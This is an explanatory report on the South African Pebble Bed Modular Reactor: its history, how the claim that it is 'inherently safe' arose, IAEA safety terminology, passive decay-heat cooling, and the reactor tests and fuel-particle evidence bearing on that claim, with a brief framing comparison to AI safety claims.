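# Claims that a design is safe against human error: the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor and AI systems

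## The reactor, the claim and the meaning of "inherently safe"

The Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR) was a South African design for a small nuclear power station, fuelled by balls of graphite and uranium and cooled by helium gas. Eskom, the state-owned electricity utility, took up the idea in 1993. The government stopped paying for it in 2010, and nobody ever built one. Its promoters claimed that the design itself ruled out a disaster, so the public would come to no harm whatever broke and whatever the operators did. Some researchers now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI), that a system can be safe because of how it is built. Engineers and regulators have had decades to examine the argument about the reactor, though the reactor proves nothing about AI.

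### Pebbles, helium and money

In most nuclear power stations, water carries heat away from metal rods filled with uranium. The PBMR's designers replaced the water with another coolant and the rods with pebbles. Tom Ferreira, communication manager of the company behind the project, described the pebbles in the IAEA Bulletin (2004), the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each is 60 millimetres across, a little smaller than a tennis ball, and holds about 15,000 particles. A particle is a speck of uranium dioxide half a millimetre wide inside four coatings, three of carbon and one of silicon carbide. The coatings are meant to keep the radioactive products of fission from escaping.

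The pebbles lie heaped in a steel vessel lined with graphite, about 360,000 of them in the version that the website WriteMinds describes. Fresh pebbles go in at the top and used ones come out at the bottom while the reactor runs. The graphite slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Helium flows through the gaps between the pebbles, leaves at about 900°C and, in the original design, drives a turbine with no boiler in between. A single unit would have had about a sixth of the output of an ordinary nuclear plant. The reactor was called "modular" because customers were to buy several units and run them from one control room.

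Eskom made the project public in 1998 and expected commercial orders from 2004. It set up a company, PBMR (Pty) Ltd, in 1999, and partners joined in 2000. *Safety issues with the South African Pebble Bed Modular Reactor* (Thomas, 2008) lists their pledges towards a feasibility phase as 25% from South Africa's Industrial Development Corporation, 22.5% from the British state company British Nuclear Fuels and 12.5% from the American utility Exelon. Exelon left in April 2002 and British Nuclear Fuels stopped paying in 2003. *Update on the PBMR Company* (Kriek, 2009), a set of slides that the company's chief executive showed to Parliament, reports that Eskom's board decided that developing technology was not Eskom's business, and that the government took over in 2004.

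The PBMR's design kept changing, so claims that it was safe did not always refer to the same reactor. Fig (2010), in *Nuclear energy rethink?*, a history of the project, counted five modifications. The electrical output rose from 110 megawatts to 125, 137 and then 165, before falling to 80 in 2009. The estimated cost of a pilot reactor and its fuel plant rose from R1.1 billion in 1998 to R32 billion in August 2009, while the completion date slipped from 2003 to around 2020. The changes in output matter for safety because how hot a core gets after its cooling fails depends on its power and size. Thomas notes that the increase from 110 to 165 megawatts left the dimensions essentially unchanged.

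In her 2010 *Address by the Minister of Public Enterprises* to the National Assembly, Hogan explained why the government had given up on the project. The company had found neither an anchor customer nor another investor, it kept missing deadlines, and it might need a further R30 billion. The project had already cost R9.244 billion, of which the government had put in 80.3%, Eskom 8.8%, the American reactor builder Westinghouse and the Industrial Development Corporation 4.9% each, and Exelon 1.1%. Safety was not among Hogan's reasons. She told the assembly that there was no doubt about the validity of the technology and that its safety features were "inherent in the physics of the design". Parts of a pressure vessel had already been made in Spain, and according to WriteMinds, workers cut them up while non-proliferation officials watched.

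The company kept its designs and patents in storage, under a status called "care and maintenance". The South African cabinet lifted that status in November 2025, which gives the state nuclear corporation Necsa a legal basis to look for partners and revive the project (Creamer, 2025, *Cabinet officially lifts PBMR from care and maintenance*).

### A sentence without an author

The strongest version of the safety claim also has the weakest source. It appears, tagged "citation needed", in an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Pebble bed modular reactor* from 12 March 2009. According to the article, the reactor's inherently safe features mean that "no human error or equipment failure" can cause "an accident that would ...".

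Later editors replaced the tag with a footnote to an article by Steve Thomas, a professor of energy policy at the University of Greenwich, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The article does not contain the sentence or anything like it. In it, Thomas attacked the project, called the company's assumption about maximum fuel temperature "far too optimistic" and asked for an inquiry into who had known what. The article also appeared too late to be the sentence's source, since the magazine published it on 1 April 2009, almost three weeks after the archived Wikipedia page.

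The undated WriteMinds article about the mothballed company contains the same sentence, stated as fact by the writer. It also contains the surrounding sentences from the 2009 encyclopedia entry, including the "some seven hundred people" at head office and the thousand-odd elsewhere. Either one text was taken from the other or both were taken from a third. A third text would probably have been company publicity, since few people outside the company would have known the headcount, but that is a guess. The sentence is not in the company's safety sheet for American readers, Ferreira's magazine article, the company's published answers to its critics or Kriek's slides for Parliament. The company should not be held responsible for the sentence unless it is found in something published under the company's name.

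### What the company did write

The PBMR company's undated safety sheet, held in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the reactor as "inherently safe" because of its design, materials, fuel and "the natural physics involved". Its main evidence is a filmed test at the AVR, a German experimental pebble bed reactor, in which the operators stopped the flow of coolant and left the control rods out. The company wrote that this test "proved that a reactor core meltdown was impossible". It also declared safety-grade backup systems obsolete, along with most of the off-site emergency plans that conventional reactors require.

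The sheet's wording is more modest than that in two places. The company wrote that in a worst case the plant needs no human intervention "in the short or medium term", which leaves open what happens afterwards. The company also allowed that a severe accident could release some radioactivity. If both main gas pipes broke and air got in, the core would lose less than a millionth of its radioactivity per day, some 10,000 times too little to require emergency action off the site.

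Ferreira's 2004 article in the IAEA Bulletin has almost the same passage about the German test as the sheet, with two differences. The article says the test showed that a meltdown was "not credible", a phrase nuclear engineers use for events too improbable to design against. It also reports no deterioration of the fuel beyond the "normal design failure fraction", the small share of particles that the designers expect to be faulty anyway, while the sheet reports no deterioration at all. Because the sheet is undated, it is unclear whether the company softened or hardened its wording over time.

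The company used different wording for different readers. In August 2009 Kriek told members of Parliament that the technology's improved safety "renders HTR's catastrophe free" (HTRs are high-temperature reactors). In about the same year, the company was more guarded when it answered technical criticism in Nuclear Engineering International, saying that no "large-scale" fuel damage can occur and that "practically all" the radioactivity that leaves the fuel stays in the building. The design also had a double-redundant system for removing the core's remaining heat if active cooling stopped, which the company described as "mainly for investment protection". Critics had objected to the vocabulary from early on. *The Pebble Bed Modular Reactor*, by the American research institute IEER, called "inherently safe" an "inherently misleading term".

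### Why "very unlikely" would not do

Eskom explained its choice of reactor and the origin of the safety claim in Nuclear Engineering International around 1998. In 1993 the utility had looked again at ordinary water-cooled reactors and rejected them because of cost and public acceptance. It traced both problems to the possibility of a serious accident, and concluded that nuclear power could compete only if designers removed that possibility, "however remote". It therefore required that "no physical process, however unlikely," create a significant radiation hazard beyond the site boundary.

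The PBMR had to compete with cheap South African coal, burnt in large stations beside the mines. Eskom wanted to match those stations on price and to be able to build reactors anywhere, especially near coastal cities far from the coalfields. It estimated a generating cost of 1.43 US cents per kilowatt-hour and modelled sales of 20 reactors a year abroad and 10 at home. It argued that a PBMR could count as "a normal industrial plant" for siting and emergency planning. In the PBMR safety sheet, the company called the inherently safe design "fundamental to the cost reduction".

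This was a legitimate approach, since removing a hazard is often cheaper than guarding against it, and chemical engineers had been urging the same thing for years. But it meant the project could not easily weaken its safety claim. If "impossible" became "very unlikely", the reactor might need emergency plans and backup systems after all, as well as the gas-tight containment building that the designers had left out. Thomas judged that the containment building alone would have made the cost prohibitive.

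The PBMR was meant to be "catastrophe-free" irrespective of probability, yet Eskom supported the design by citing an audit by John Gittus that compared risks. The audit gave an index of 37 to the public risk from accidents at a typical French pressurised water reactor, including a Chernobyl-sized one, and an index below 0.1 to the most severe accidents at a PBMR. If these figures are right, the PBMR's risk is more than 370 times lower, which is an excellent reason to prefer it. But a small risk still falls short of the design requirement, which was to rule out catastrophe altogether.

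### The IAEA's definitions

The IAEA tried to settle the terminology before Eskom began work on the reactor. In the late 1980s it gathered reactor specialists, who were using words such as "passive" and "inherent" in conflicting ways. The resulting *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) applied a "sanity test" that ruled out any definition under which someone could have called Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe from what people knew before those accidents.

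The drafters defined an *inherent safety characteristic* as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. Their example is a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else goes wrong. They equated this with absolute safety, which is not a matter of probability. They took the idea from Trevor Kletz, a British writer on safety in the chemical industry whose book on the subject was *Cheaper, Safer Plants*.

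The word "specified" matters because a power reactor contains several hazards: the radioactive fission products and the heat they give off, the potential for a runaway chain reaction, and the energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. A designer would have to eliminate all of them before calling the whole plant inherently safe, and the drafters thought this impossible for reactors of practical size. They therefore advised against using the phrase without qualification for any entire plant or reactor. Thirteen years later the agency's magazine printed Ferreira's statement that the German test had achieved "an inherently safe nuclear reactor design".

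*Passive* safety is a weaker property. A passive component needs no external input, such as power, a signal or human action, to operate. It relies on gravity, natural circulation, the properties of materials or stored energy, so a power cut or an inattentive operator cannot disable it. It can still crack, corrode, become blocked or be sabotaged. The IAEA distinguished four grades, from devices in which nothing moves down to systems that need an external signal to start but then run by themselves. A core that cools only by radiating and conducting heat outwards belongs in the top grade.

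The other three terms are narrower, and each needs something filled in before it means anything:

- *Fail-safe* describes a component or system that a given failure leads directly to a safe condition. One has to name the failure, because the same system may be fail-safe against one fault and helpless against another.
- A *grace period* is the time during which a plant stays safe after an accident without any action by its staff. To calculate it, one has to state which accidents count and how large a radiation dose outside the plant is acceptable.
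- *Foolproof* means safe against human error or misguided human action. The drafters had in mind people who mean well and get it wrong, which leaves saboteurs out.

Under these definitions, some of the safety claims for the PBMR are stronger than others. Helium does not burn or react chemically, so using it as the coolant eliminates a hazard, and "inherent" is the right word for that. The graphite remains a hazard because it corrodes if oxygen reaches it while it is hot, though the company argued that oxygen could not get in. The designers did not eliminate decay heat either, which fission products keep releasing after the chain reaction stops. They argued that it would escape through the vessel wall before the fuel got too hot. That is a high grade of passive safety, but it depends on a calculated temperature staying below a measured limit, and the 1991 drafters had wanted definitions that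 could be applied without a computer program. The promise that no human intervention is necessary in the short or medium term describes a grace period. The anonymous sentence on Wikipedia is a much stronger claim, which would require the plant to be foolproof and also proof against every equipment failure.

The IAEA's 2023 guide, *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, repeats the warning about "inherently safe" and adds others. The IAEA rejects "catastrophe free", which Eskom and Kriek both used, because it implies an absolute safety that is "unrealistic". It also rejects "walk away safe" because the phrase suggests that operators would leave during an accident. It points out that a vendor may claim a small emergency planning zone or none, but that local regulations determine the zone's required size.

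### Five links

"No human error or equipment failure can cause harm" is really several claims joined end to end, and it is true only if all of them are:

1. Heat escapes. With the pumps stopped and the helium gone, the core sheds its decay heat fast enough that the fuel never gets hotter than about 1,600°C.
2. The fuel holds. At that temperature, and after years of ordinary use, the coated particles keep their radioactivity inside.
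3. Nothing else attacks the core, whether air, water or a surge in the chain reaction.
4. People cannot defeat these protections by what they do or fail to do.
5. Engineers know all of this well enough to say "cannot".

The claims about heat and fuel depend on each other, because a core that peaks at 1,600°C is safe only if its fuel particles survive that temperature. An error in either the peak temperature or the particles' limit therefore undermines both claims. A plant that needs nothing from its control room operators largely meets the claim about people if "human error" covers only those operators. But if the term also covers the people who design the core, make the pebbles and calculate the temperatures, a wrong calculation is itself a human error, so the claim also promises that the calculations behind it are correct.

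No PBMR ever ran, so nobody can check these claims against the reactor itself. The design record is also incomplete. According to Thomas in Nuclear Engineering International, the company repeatedly said from 2002 onwards that it was within six months of giving South Africa's regulator a complete design, but it never did. The evidence comes from related reactors and from laboratory tests that heated and irradiated the fuel on its own. The AVR at Jülich produced 15 megawatts of electricity between 1967 and 1988, and a larger German plant, the THTR-300, ran for a few years in the 1980s. China has since completed the HTR-PM, which the IAEA calls the first modular high-temperature reactor.

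None of these is a PBMR. In the AVR the gas flowed upwards through the pebbles, while in the PBMR it was to flow down. The company relied on the similarity between the reactors when it cited the coolant test. In Nuclear Engineering International, it pointed to this difference when critics brought up the AVR's unexpectedly high fuel temperatures. Either argument can be sound engineering, but a result from the AVR, good or bad, is evidence about the PBMR only to the extent that the two cores are alike in the features that affect that result.

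## How the core is meant to cool itself without pumps or operators

The claim about heat has more support from physics and experiments than the other four. It concerns an accident called a depressurised loss of forced cooling, in which a large pipe breaks and helium escapes until the pressure in the reactor matches that of the air outside. Nothing then drives gas through the core, and no operator intervenes. In a pressurised loss of forced cooling, which is milder, the flow stops but the helium stays in the vessel.

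The fuel stays below about 1,600°C only if the chain reaction dies away as the core heats up and the decay heat then escapes through the surrounding graphite and steel.

### How heat stops the chain reaction

A chain reaction runs steadily when each generation of neutrons causes as many fissions as the last. The fractional surplus or shortfall is called *reactivity*. About nine-tenths of the uranium in a PBMR pebble is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. It absorbs more of them as it gets hotter, which lowers reactivity. Heating the graphite among the fuel also lowers reactivity, but heating the reflector, a graphite wall around the core, raises it because hot graphite captures fewer neutrons.

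Reitsma's *Pebble Bed HTGRs*, a set of IAEA lecture slides, gives figures for this effect. At operating temperature, each degree of warming changes reactivity by −0.0032% through the fuel, −0.0031% through the graphite among the fuel and +0.0026% through the reflectors. The total is about −0.0037% per degree, so heating the core 100 degrees above its usual temperature lowers reactivity by almost 0.4%, enough to stop the chain reaction. The effect doesn't depend on any device or on the helium, so it comes close to what the IAEA means by an inherent characteristic.

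When the core cools, it regains the reactivity it lost by heating up. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, builds up for some hours after shutdown and then decays, which restores more reactivity. Unless rods or other absorbers go in, the chain reaction eventually restarts and settles at a low power that matches the heat leaking out. The PBMR company described a core that "shut itself down within a few minutes" in its safety sheet, which is accurate only for the first few hours.

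### The heat that remains

A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the decay heat left after shutdown:

P/P0 = 0.0622 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P is the decay heat, P0 the reactor's power before shutdown, t the seconds since shutdown and T the seconds for which the reactor ran beforehand. The first term shrinks as short-lived fission products disappear. The second is a correction for the long-lived ones, which have not had time to build up fully. (The PBMR's designers used a more detailed German standard, DIN 25485.)

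A pebble spends an average of 954 days, or 82 million seconds, in the PBMR's core, according to *Special Study 20.2* (Mulder 2007), a design study that the PBMR company approved for an American reactor project. With that value for T, the term in brackets one hour after shutdown is 0.194 − 0.026 = 0.168, and the decay heat is 0.0622 × 0.168, or about 1% of full power. The figures below come from the same calculation for other times, with an ordinary water-cooled reactor of 3,000 MW for comparison. All these figures are megawatts of heat, and a power station turns well under half of its heat into electricity.

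| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 400 MW PBMR | 3,000 MW water-cooled reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.8% | 15 MW | 113 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.05% | 4.2 MW | 31 MW |
| 1 day | 0.48% | 1.9 MW | 14 MW |
| 45 hours | 0.40% | 1.6 MW | 12 MW |
| 1 week | 0.27% | 1.1 MW | 8 MW |

An hour after shutdown, the large reactor still makes enough heat to boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second, so it needs pumps and a water supply. The heat also declines slowly, only halving between the first hour and the end of the first day.

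In the first 45 hours after shutdown, the PBMR's decay heat adds up to about as much as the reactor produces in a quarter of an hour at full power, and that heat spreads through hundreds of tonnes of graphite. The core therefore warms over days. Its temperature peaks when the core loses heat as fast as decay produces it.

### Why power density and size matter

Heat crosses the pebble bed by conduction where pebbles touch and by radiation between them. It then passes through the reflector, a steel barrel and the steel pressure vessel to a cooling system on the walls of the surrounding cavity. Each step requires a temperature difference, so the fuel deep inside has to be much hotter than the vessel.

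A simple model shows how much hotter. Take a long solid cylinder of radius R that generates q''' watts in every cubic metre and conducts heat with conductivity k. The heat made inside any radius r has to cross the surface at r, so the flow per square metre there is q'''r/2. Dividing by k gives the steepness of the temperature at that radius, and adding up from the centre to the edge gives the total rise:

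ΔT = q'''R²/4k

Doubling the power density doubles the temperature rise from edge to centre, and doubling the radius quadruples it. If the PBMR's 400 MW came from a solid cylinder of pebbles with the core's real outer dimensions, 3.7 metres across and 11 metres high, the decay heat after 45 hours would be about 13,600 watts per cubic metre. With k at 20 watts per metre per degree, a round figure for a hot pebble bed, the centre would be about 580 degrees hotter than the edge. A water-cooled core generates around 100 MW per cubic metre at full power. With a radius of 1.6 metres and the same k, the formula gives a rise of almost 13,000 degrees after the same 45 hours, so the core would melt long before it could lose its heat this way.

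The formula also shows why designers cannot get more power just by widening the core. The power per metre of height is q'''πR², so the temperature rise equals that power divided by 4πk and does not depend on the radius. In a wider core with the same power per metre, each cubic metre produces less heat, but the heat has further to travel, and the two effects cancel. More power therefore needs a taller core, but added height causes problems with gas pressure and stability. Reitsma puts the power limit for a solid cylindrical core at about 250 MW.

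Placing the fuel in a ring around a core of plain graphite reduces this temperature rise, because none of the fuel is then far from the outer wall. For a ring with inner radius a and outer radius R, the same reasoning gives ΔT = (q'''/4k)[R² − a² − 2a² ln(R/a)]. The PBMR's ring ran from 1.0 to 1.85 metres, so with the same 400 MW and the same conductivity the rise is about 290 degrees, half that of the solid cylinder. These are steady-state figures for the pebbles alone. The reflector, the barrel and the gaps between them add several hundred degrees.

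### How the PBMR's designers spent the margin

Mulder's study describes how the design reached 400 MW. It began as a copy of the German HTR-Module, a 200 MW design that nobody built, with a core 3 metres across. The South Africans wanted hotter gas to drive a turbine directly, which would have cut the German core's output to 170 MW. Rearranging the fuel raised this to 190 MW, and widening the core to 3.5 metres raised it to 220 MW. In February 1998 the team chose to place the fuel in a ring around loose graphite balls that moved down with it, which raised the output to 268 MW.

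Then the suppliers' prices came in above target, so the engineers looked for more power within the same vessel diameter. They reached 302 MW by making the core half a metre taller and the reflector thinner. Further analysis showed that almost half of the helium would bypass the fuel, much of it through the loose graphite balls. The hottest fuel would have run about 150 degrees hotter in ordinary operation, and 100 to 1,000 times as much radioactive silver and caesium would have escaped. The team therefore replaced the balls with a solid graphite column 2 metres across, enlarged the core again and raised the power to 400 MW.

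Thomas's point that the dimensions hardly changed is fair for the vessel, which stayed about 6.2 metres across. But the space for fuel grew by about a third between the 268 MW and 400 MW versions, while the power grew by half.

For the 400 MW core, Mulder gives two calculations of the hottest fuel temperature after the helium escapes. The peak is 1,499°C after 45 hours in a program called VSOP-A, and 1,567°C after 46 hours in TINTE, the program the company had chosen for its safety report. The margin below 1,600°C is 101 degrees in the first and 33 degrees in the second, so the programs differ by about twice the smaller margin. Mulder made some pessimistic assumptions, such as an instant loss of pressure and graphite worn by about 24 years of full-power running. Otherwise the figures are best estimates with no allowance for error, because the analysts classed the accident as too unlikely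 to need one.

Mulder also worked out what more power would do to a core of the same shape. The American project wanted gas entering at 350°C and leaving at 950°C, and under those conditions the peaks were:

| Power | Hottest fuel after loss of helium | Distance from 1,600°C |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 1,494°C | 106 below |
| 450 MW | 1,580°C | 20 below |
| 500 MW | 1,668°C | 68 above |
| 600 MW | 1,835°C | 235 above |

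Each extra 50 MW raises the peak fuel temperature by about 85°C. The study still recommended 500 MW, because the reactor would produce a quarter more power and cost no more to build. Further tests were meant to show that the fuel could withstand 1,700°C. This plan was not reckless, since only 9% of the core would have exceeded 1,600°C, and earlier German tests above that temperature had gone fairly well. But it shows that keeping the fuel below 1,600°C depended on a choice about power, which designers were willing to reconsider under pressure to cut costs. Tsinghua University in Beijing, which designed China's pebble bed reactors, has been more cautious. Dong (2025), in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP*, writes that designers commonly limit such reactors to about 200 MW to ensure inherent safety, and add more reactors when they need more power.

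### The AVR without its helium

The PBMR company gave no date, starting power or temperatures for the filmed AVR test, and it did not claim that the helium had been removed. A harder test at the same reactor in October 1988 is much better documented. *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiment at the AVR Gas-Cooled Reactor*, by Kruger and Cleveland, describes the AVR as the only nuclear power plant that had been deliberately put through the conditions of a loss-of-coolant accident.

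Pumping out the helium took three days, by which time most of the decay heat would have gone. The operators therefore shut the reactor down, cooled it and reduced it to atmospheric pressure first. They then restarted the chain reaction at about 4 MW to bring the core back to the temperatures it reached at its full power of 46 MW. Next they stopped the blowers and used the control rods to make the fission power fall as decay heat would have fallen after a sudden accident. Two attempts in May had ended after 28 and 37 hours because the rods were approaching their licensed temperature, but the October test ran for five days.

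Temperatures in the graphite nearest the centre rose by 300 degrees, peaked at 860°C after about 13 hours and then fell. To measure the fuel region itself, the operators had added graphite pebbles containing wires that melt at known temperatures. Eight of these near the hottest part of the core recorded 1,080°C, well below the 1,250°C allowed for the fuel. The licensing calculations, which were deliberately pessimistic, had predicted higher temperatures than those measured. In ordinary operation, however, the AVR's fuel had run hotter than predicted, which matters more for the claim about fuel.

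The AVR test is good evidence that a small pebble bed can lose its decay heat without helium pressure or pumps, but weaker evidence for the PBMR's particular route. The AVR's steam generator sat above the core in the same vessel, and the operators kept water flowing through it so that its tubes would not overheat. The heat went into the steam generator, and the wall of the inner vessel warmed by only 15 degrees halfway up the core. In a PBMR the heat would have had to leave through the vessel wall. The test also did not show a core shutting itself down, since the operators were deliberately keeping the chain reaction going.

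### Tests without shutdown rods

Evidence on self-shutdown comes from the HTR-10, a 10 MW pebble bed reactor at Tsinghua University. *Thermal behavior of the HTR-10 under combined PLOFC and ATWS condition* (Gou, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reanalyses two tests from 2003. The operators withdrew one control rod and blocked both shutdown systems while the reactor was running at 3 MW. They added 0.1% of reactivity over one minute in the first test and 0.5% over two minutes in the second. The protection system switched off the blower and isolated the steam generator, so the core also lost its cooling.

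Power jumped, and then the rising temperature stopped the chain reaction. Later, as the core cooled, the reaction restarted, and its heat output rose and fell before settling at the low level that the cavity cooling system could remove. Nobody could measure the fuel temperature directly, but Gou and colleagues calculated that in the first test it never rose above its starting value of 843°C, because helium circulating naturally inside the vessel moved heat from the bottom of the core to the top. Their program's results matched the measured temperatures well, though they were up to 40 degrees too low for part of the vessel wall.

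In July 2005 the operators stopped the blower at the full 10 MW instead of 3 MW, again without inserting the rods. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) has since done the same at 30 MW in its HTTR, a reactor that uses similar coated particles in graphite blocks instead of pebbles. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that in the March 2024 test, power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes, rose again after about 14 hours and settled at 1.2%, with the fuel at roughly 800°C. In a 2022 test at only 9 MW, the agency also switched off the cooling system around the vessel, according to JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests*.

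### The HTR-PM, a commercial plant

China's HTR-PM at Shidao Bay has two pebble bed reactors, each designed for 250 MW of heat, which drive one turbine. In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua cut the cooling to each reactor in turn while it ran at 200 MW. Zhang and colleagues published the results in the journal Joule in July 2024. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, the tests were the first to show passive cooling in a reactor of more than about 45 MW.

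The engineers switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and water pumps, and isolated the steam generators. Decay heat could then leave only through the vessel wall, to a cavity cooler that needs no power. Nuclear Engineering International reported that temperatures stabilised after about 35 hours. This is the best evidence so far that cooling through the vessel wall works in a reactor of useful size.

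Press accounts made the test sound broader than it was. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that the reactors "moderated their own nuclear reactions". GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation, reports in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that the power cut also triggered the shutdown rods. Dong's announcement calls the experiments "loss-of-coolant tests", but the helium stayed in the reactors and the engineers controlled its pressure to protect the equipment. GRS cites only calculations for an accident in which the helium escapes.

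For the PBMR at 400 MW, Mulder calculated a peak of 1,320°C if the flow stopped with the helium still at full pressure, and 1,499°C, or 179°C higher, if the helium was gone. The HTR-PM also produces less heat per cubic metre. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, drawing on the Joule paper, gives its power density as about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, compared with 4.77 for the PBMR that Mulder analysed.

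The reactors were also nearly new. Neutron damage makes graphite conduct heat less well, which is why Mulder assumed a core that had run for 24 years. The first HTR-PM reactor started its chain reaction in September 2021, and the plant has run well below capacity since. World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1* reports that it produced 15.6% of its possible output in 2024 and 43.8% in 2025. The average for Chinese nuclear plants in 2025 was 93%, according to World Energy's *PK of Capacity Factors of China's Nuclear Power Units in 2025* (2026). Low output does not make a reactor unsafe, but it means that two years of commercial operation have added the equivalent of only about seven months at full output. Repeating the test after some decades would show how much the graphite's ageing matters.

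### The starting conditions

The main tests began from different states:

| Reactor and test | Power being tested | Helium | Chain reaction | Main route for the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVR, 1988 | Decay heat from 46 MW, simulated | Pumped out | Operators kept it going | Steam generator |
| HTR-10, 2003 | 3 MW | Under pressure | Stopped by heat, rods blocked | Vessel wall |
| HTR-PM, 2023 | 200 MW per reactor | Under pressure | Stopped with rods | Vessel wall |
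| HTTR, 2024 | 30 MW | Under pressure | Stopped by heat, rods blocked | Vessel wall |

Together the experiments make the basic physics very hard to doubt. A hot core of this type stops its own chain reaction, and a fairly new 200 MW pebble bed that still has its helium cools through its vessel wall once the rods are in. The PBMR's worst case was a 400 MW ring of pebbles with old graphite and no helium. Nobody has tested anything close to that, so the evidence for it is a calculation. The experiments support the calculation by showing that programs of this kind predict temperatures reasonably well, but a margin of 33 degrees is small enough to require better accuracy than that. At 200 MW the margin would have been much larger. Mulder's own study argued that only a commercial-size reactor, not a small test reactor, could demonstrate a ring-shaped core.

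## Whether the fuel holds its radioactivity: the record of the AVR

A calculated peak of 1,567°C is reassuring only if the fuel retains its radioactive material at that temperature. The PBMR had no gas-tight building, so its coated fuel particles had to provide much of the containment that steel and concrete provide at other plants. Evidence about the particles comes from laboratory furnace tests, in which the better fuel retained radioactive material well, and from the AVR, where large amounts of radioactive metal escaped into the cooling circuit during ordinary operation.

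### Inside a particle

The innermost of the four coatings is porous carbon, which gives fission gases somewhere to collect. The next three are dense carbon, silicon carbide and more dense carbon. Engineers call this arrangement TRISO. Much of the AVR's fuel was an earlier type, BISO, which had only the porous layer and one dense carbon layer. Graphite surrounds the particles in each pebble and forms an outer shell about 5 millimetres thick that contains no fuel.

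Radioactivity can get out in three ways. Some particles have broken or badly made coatings. A little stray uranium gets into the graphite during manufacture and splits there, outside any coating. Some metals also pass through intact coatings. The PBMR company's engineers and their critics disagree about how much gets through, but the engineers accepted that some does. In a 2009 reply to their critics in Nuclear Engineering International, they wrote that the layers block gases and "most, but not all, metallic fission products".

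### What 1,600°C means

The figure comes from experiments in which German researchers heated used fuel in a furnace. Rainer Moormann, a safety researcher at the Jülich research centre beside the AVR, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that the figure means that heating modern fuel to 1,600°C for 100 hours breaks no additional particles, and that only silver diffuses out in any quantity. Both results apply to fuel of low or medium *burn-up*, the share of its heavy atoms that have already split. Moormann thought the figure too optimistic for heavily used fuel, very fast heating or longer heating.

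A hundred hours is a sensible test period for the PBMR, whose hottest fuel was expected to reach its peak temperature after about 46 hours, though a core that warms so slowly also cools slowly. *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR* (Küppers, Hahn and colleagues, 2014), a review by four outside experts for the Jülich centre and the AVR's operating company, summarises the main series of longer experiments. TRISO particles containing both uranium and thorium had lost 1.5% of their caesium after 1,000 hours at 1,600°C. In one sample of uranium dioxide fuel, the release rose steeply after 200 hours.

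The fuel's temperature in ordinary operation also affects how well it holds its radioactivity in an accident. The review describes a 2010 dissertation by D. Freis, who heated six highly burnt pebbles with TRISO particles. Pebbles that had run at about 900°C withstood 1,700°C easily, while those that had run at about 1,250°C held their caesium poorly from 1,600°C upwards. Freis concluded that designers should keep fuel below 1,000°C in ordinary operation, which would limit the outgoing helium to about 750°C. The PBMR's helium was to leave the reactor at 900°C, and according to Thomas the company expected fuel temperatures of up to 1,130°C.

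The 1,600°C limit applies to fuel with a particular history, and a plant can rely on it only if its fuel stays within that history. Küppers and colleagues considered this a weakness. The safety concept had justified leaving out other barriers, so they thought the fuel's ability to retain radioactivity had to be proven unconditionally.

### How metals get through an intact coating

Atoms of caesium, strontium and silver can work their way through a hot solid. At first almost none emerge on the far side, and then a steady leak sets in. Moormann, in *AVR prototype pebble bed reactor*, a longer paper also from 2009, gives the delay before that happens, called the breakthrough time:

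t = l²/6D

Here l is the thickness of the layer and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how readily a particular metal moves through a particular material. D rises steeply with temperature. The steady leak is proportional to D/l, so doubling the thickness quadruples the delay but only halves the leak that follows. The delays can be short because the coatings are very thin. A breakthrough time of 50 days in 35 micrometres of silicon carbide corresponds to a D of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ square metres per second.

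Moormann's breakthrough times at 1,250°C, the highest temperature that designers allowed for particles in ordinary operation, are uncertain by about a factor of ten:

| Metal | Dense carbon in BISO fuel (85 micrometres) | Silicon carbide in TRISO fuel (35 micrometres) | Graphite (5 millimetres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 | 1–10 days | 10–100 days | up to 200 days |
| Silver-110m | 1–10 days | 10–100 days | under half a day |
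| Caesium-137 | 1,000–10,000 days | 50–500 days | 1 day |

The modern TRISO coating holds caesium less well than the older coating. But TRISO fuel is made with far fewer broken particles and much less stray uranium. During the AVR's lifetime, the share of uranium outside intact coatings fell from about 1% to less than 0.01%, which for a PBMR pebble would be the contents of one or two of its 15,000 particles. However, fuel stays in a reactor for two to four years and spends about a third of that time at high temperature, which is long enough for caesium to get through the coating at 1,250°C.

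Moormann calculated how much caesium-137 would collect in the cooling circuit of a 400 MW pebble bed reactor with modern fuel after 32 years at full power. If the hottest fuel ran at 1,100°C, the total would be 25,000 gigabecquerels. (A gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second.) At 1,200°C it would be 200,000, and at 1,250°C about a million. A 150-degree error in the operating temperature therefore changes the result by a factor of 40. These totals are calculated, and other specialists left caesium diffusion out of their calculations, but the effect of temperature explains why a dispute about the fuel became a dispute about how hot the AVR had been.

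### A core without thermometers

The AVR held about 100,000 moving pebbles. Ordinary instruments could not last among them, so nobody could measure the fuel's temperature directly while the reactor ran. The builders put thermocouples (electrical thermometers) in the graphite ceiling above the pebbles. According to Küppers and colleagues, 30% of these failed, and the gas had already mixed by the time it reached the others.

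The operators relied on calculations instead, and the results changed as the programs improved. For the same power and average outlet temperature of 850°C, the program in use from 1969 gave a maximum fuel surface temperature of 940°C. Its successor in 1981 gave 989°C, and a three-dimensional program in 1984 gave 1,074°C, 134 degrees higher than the first result.

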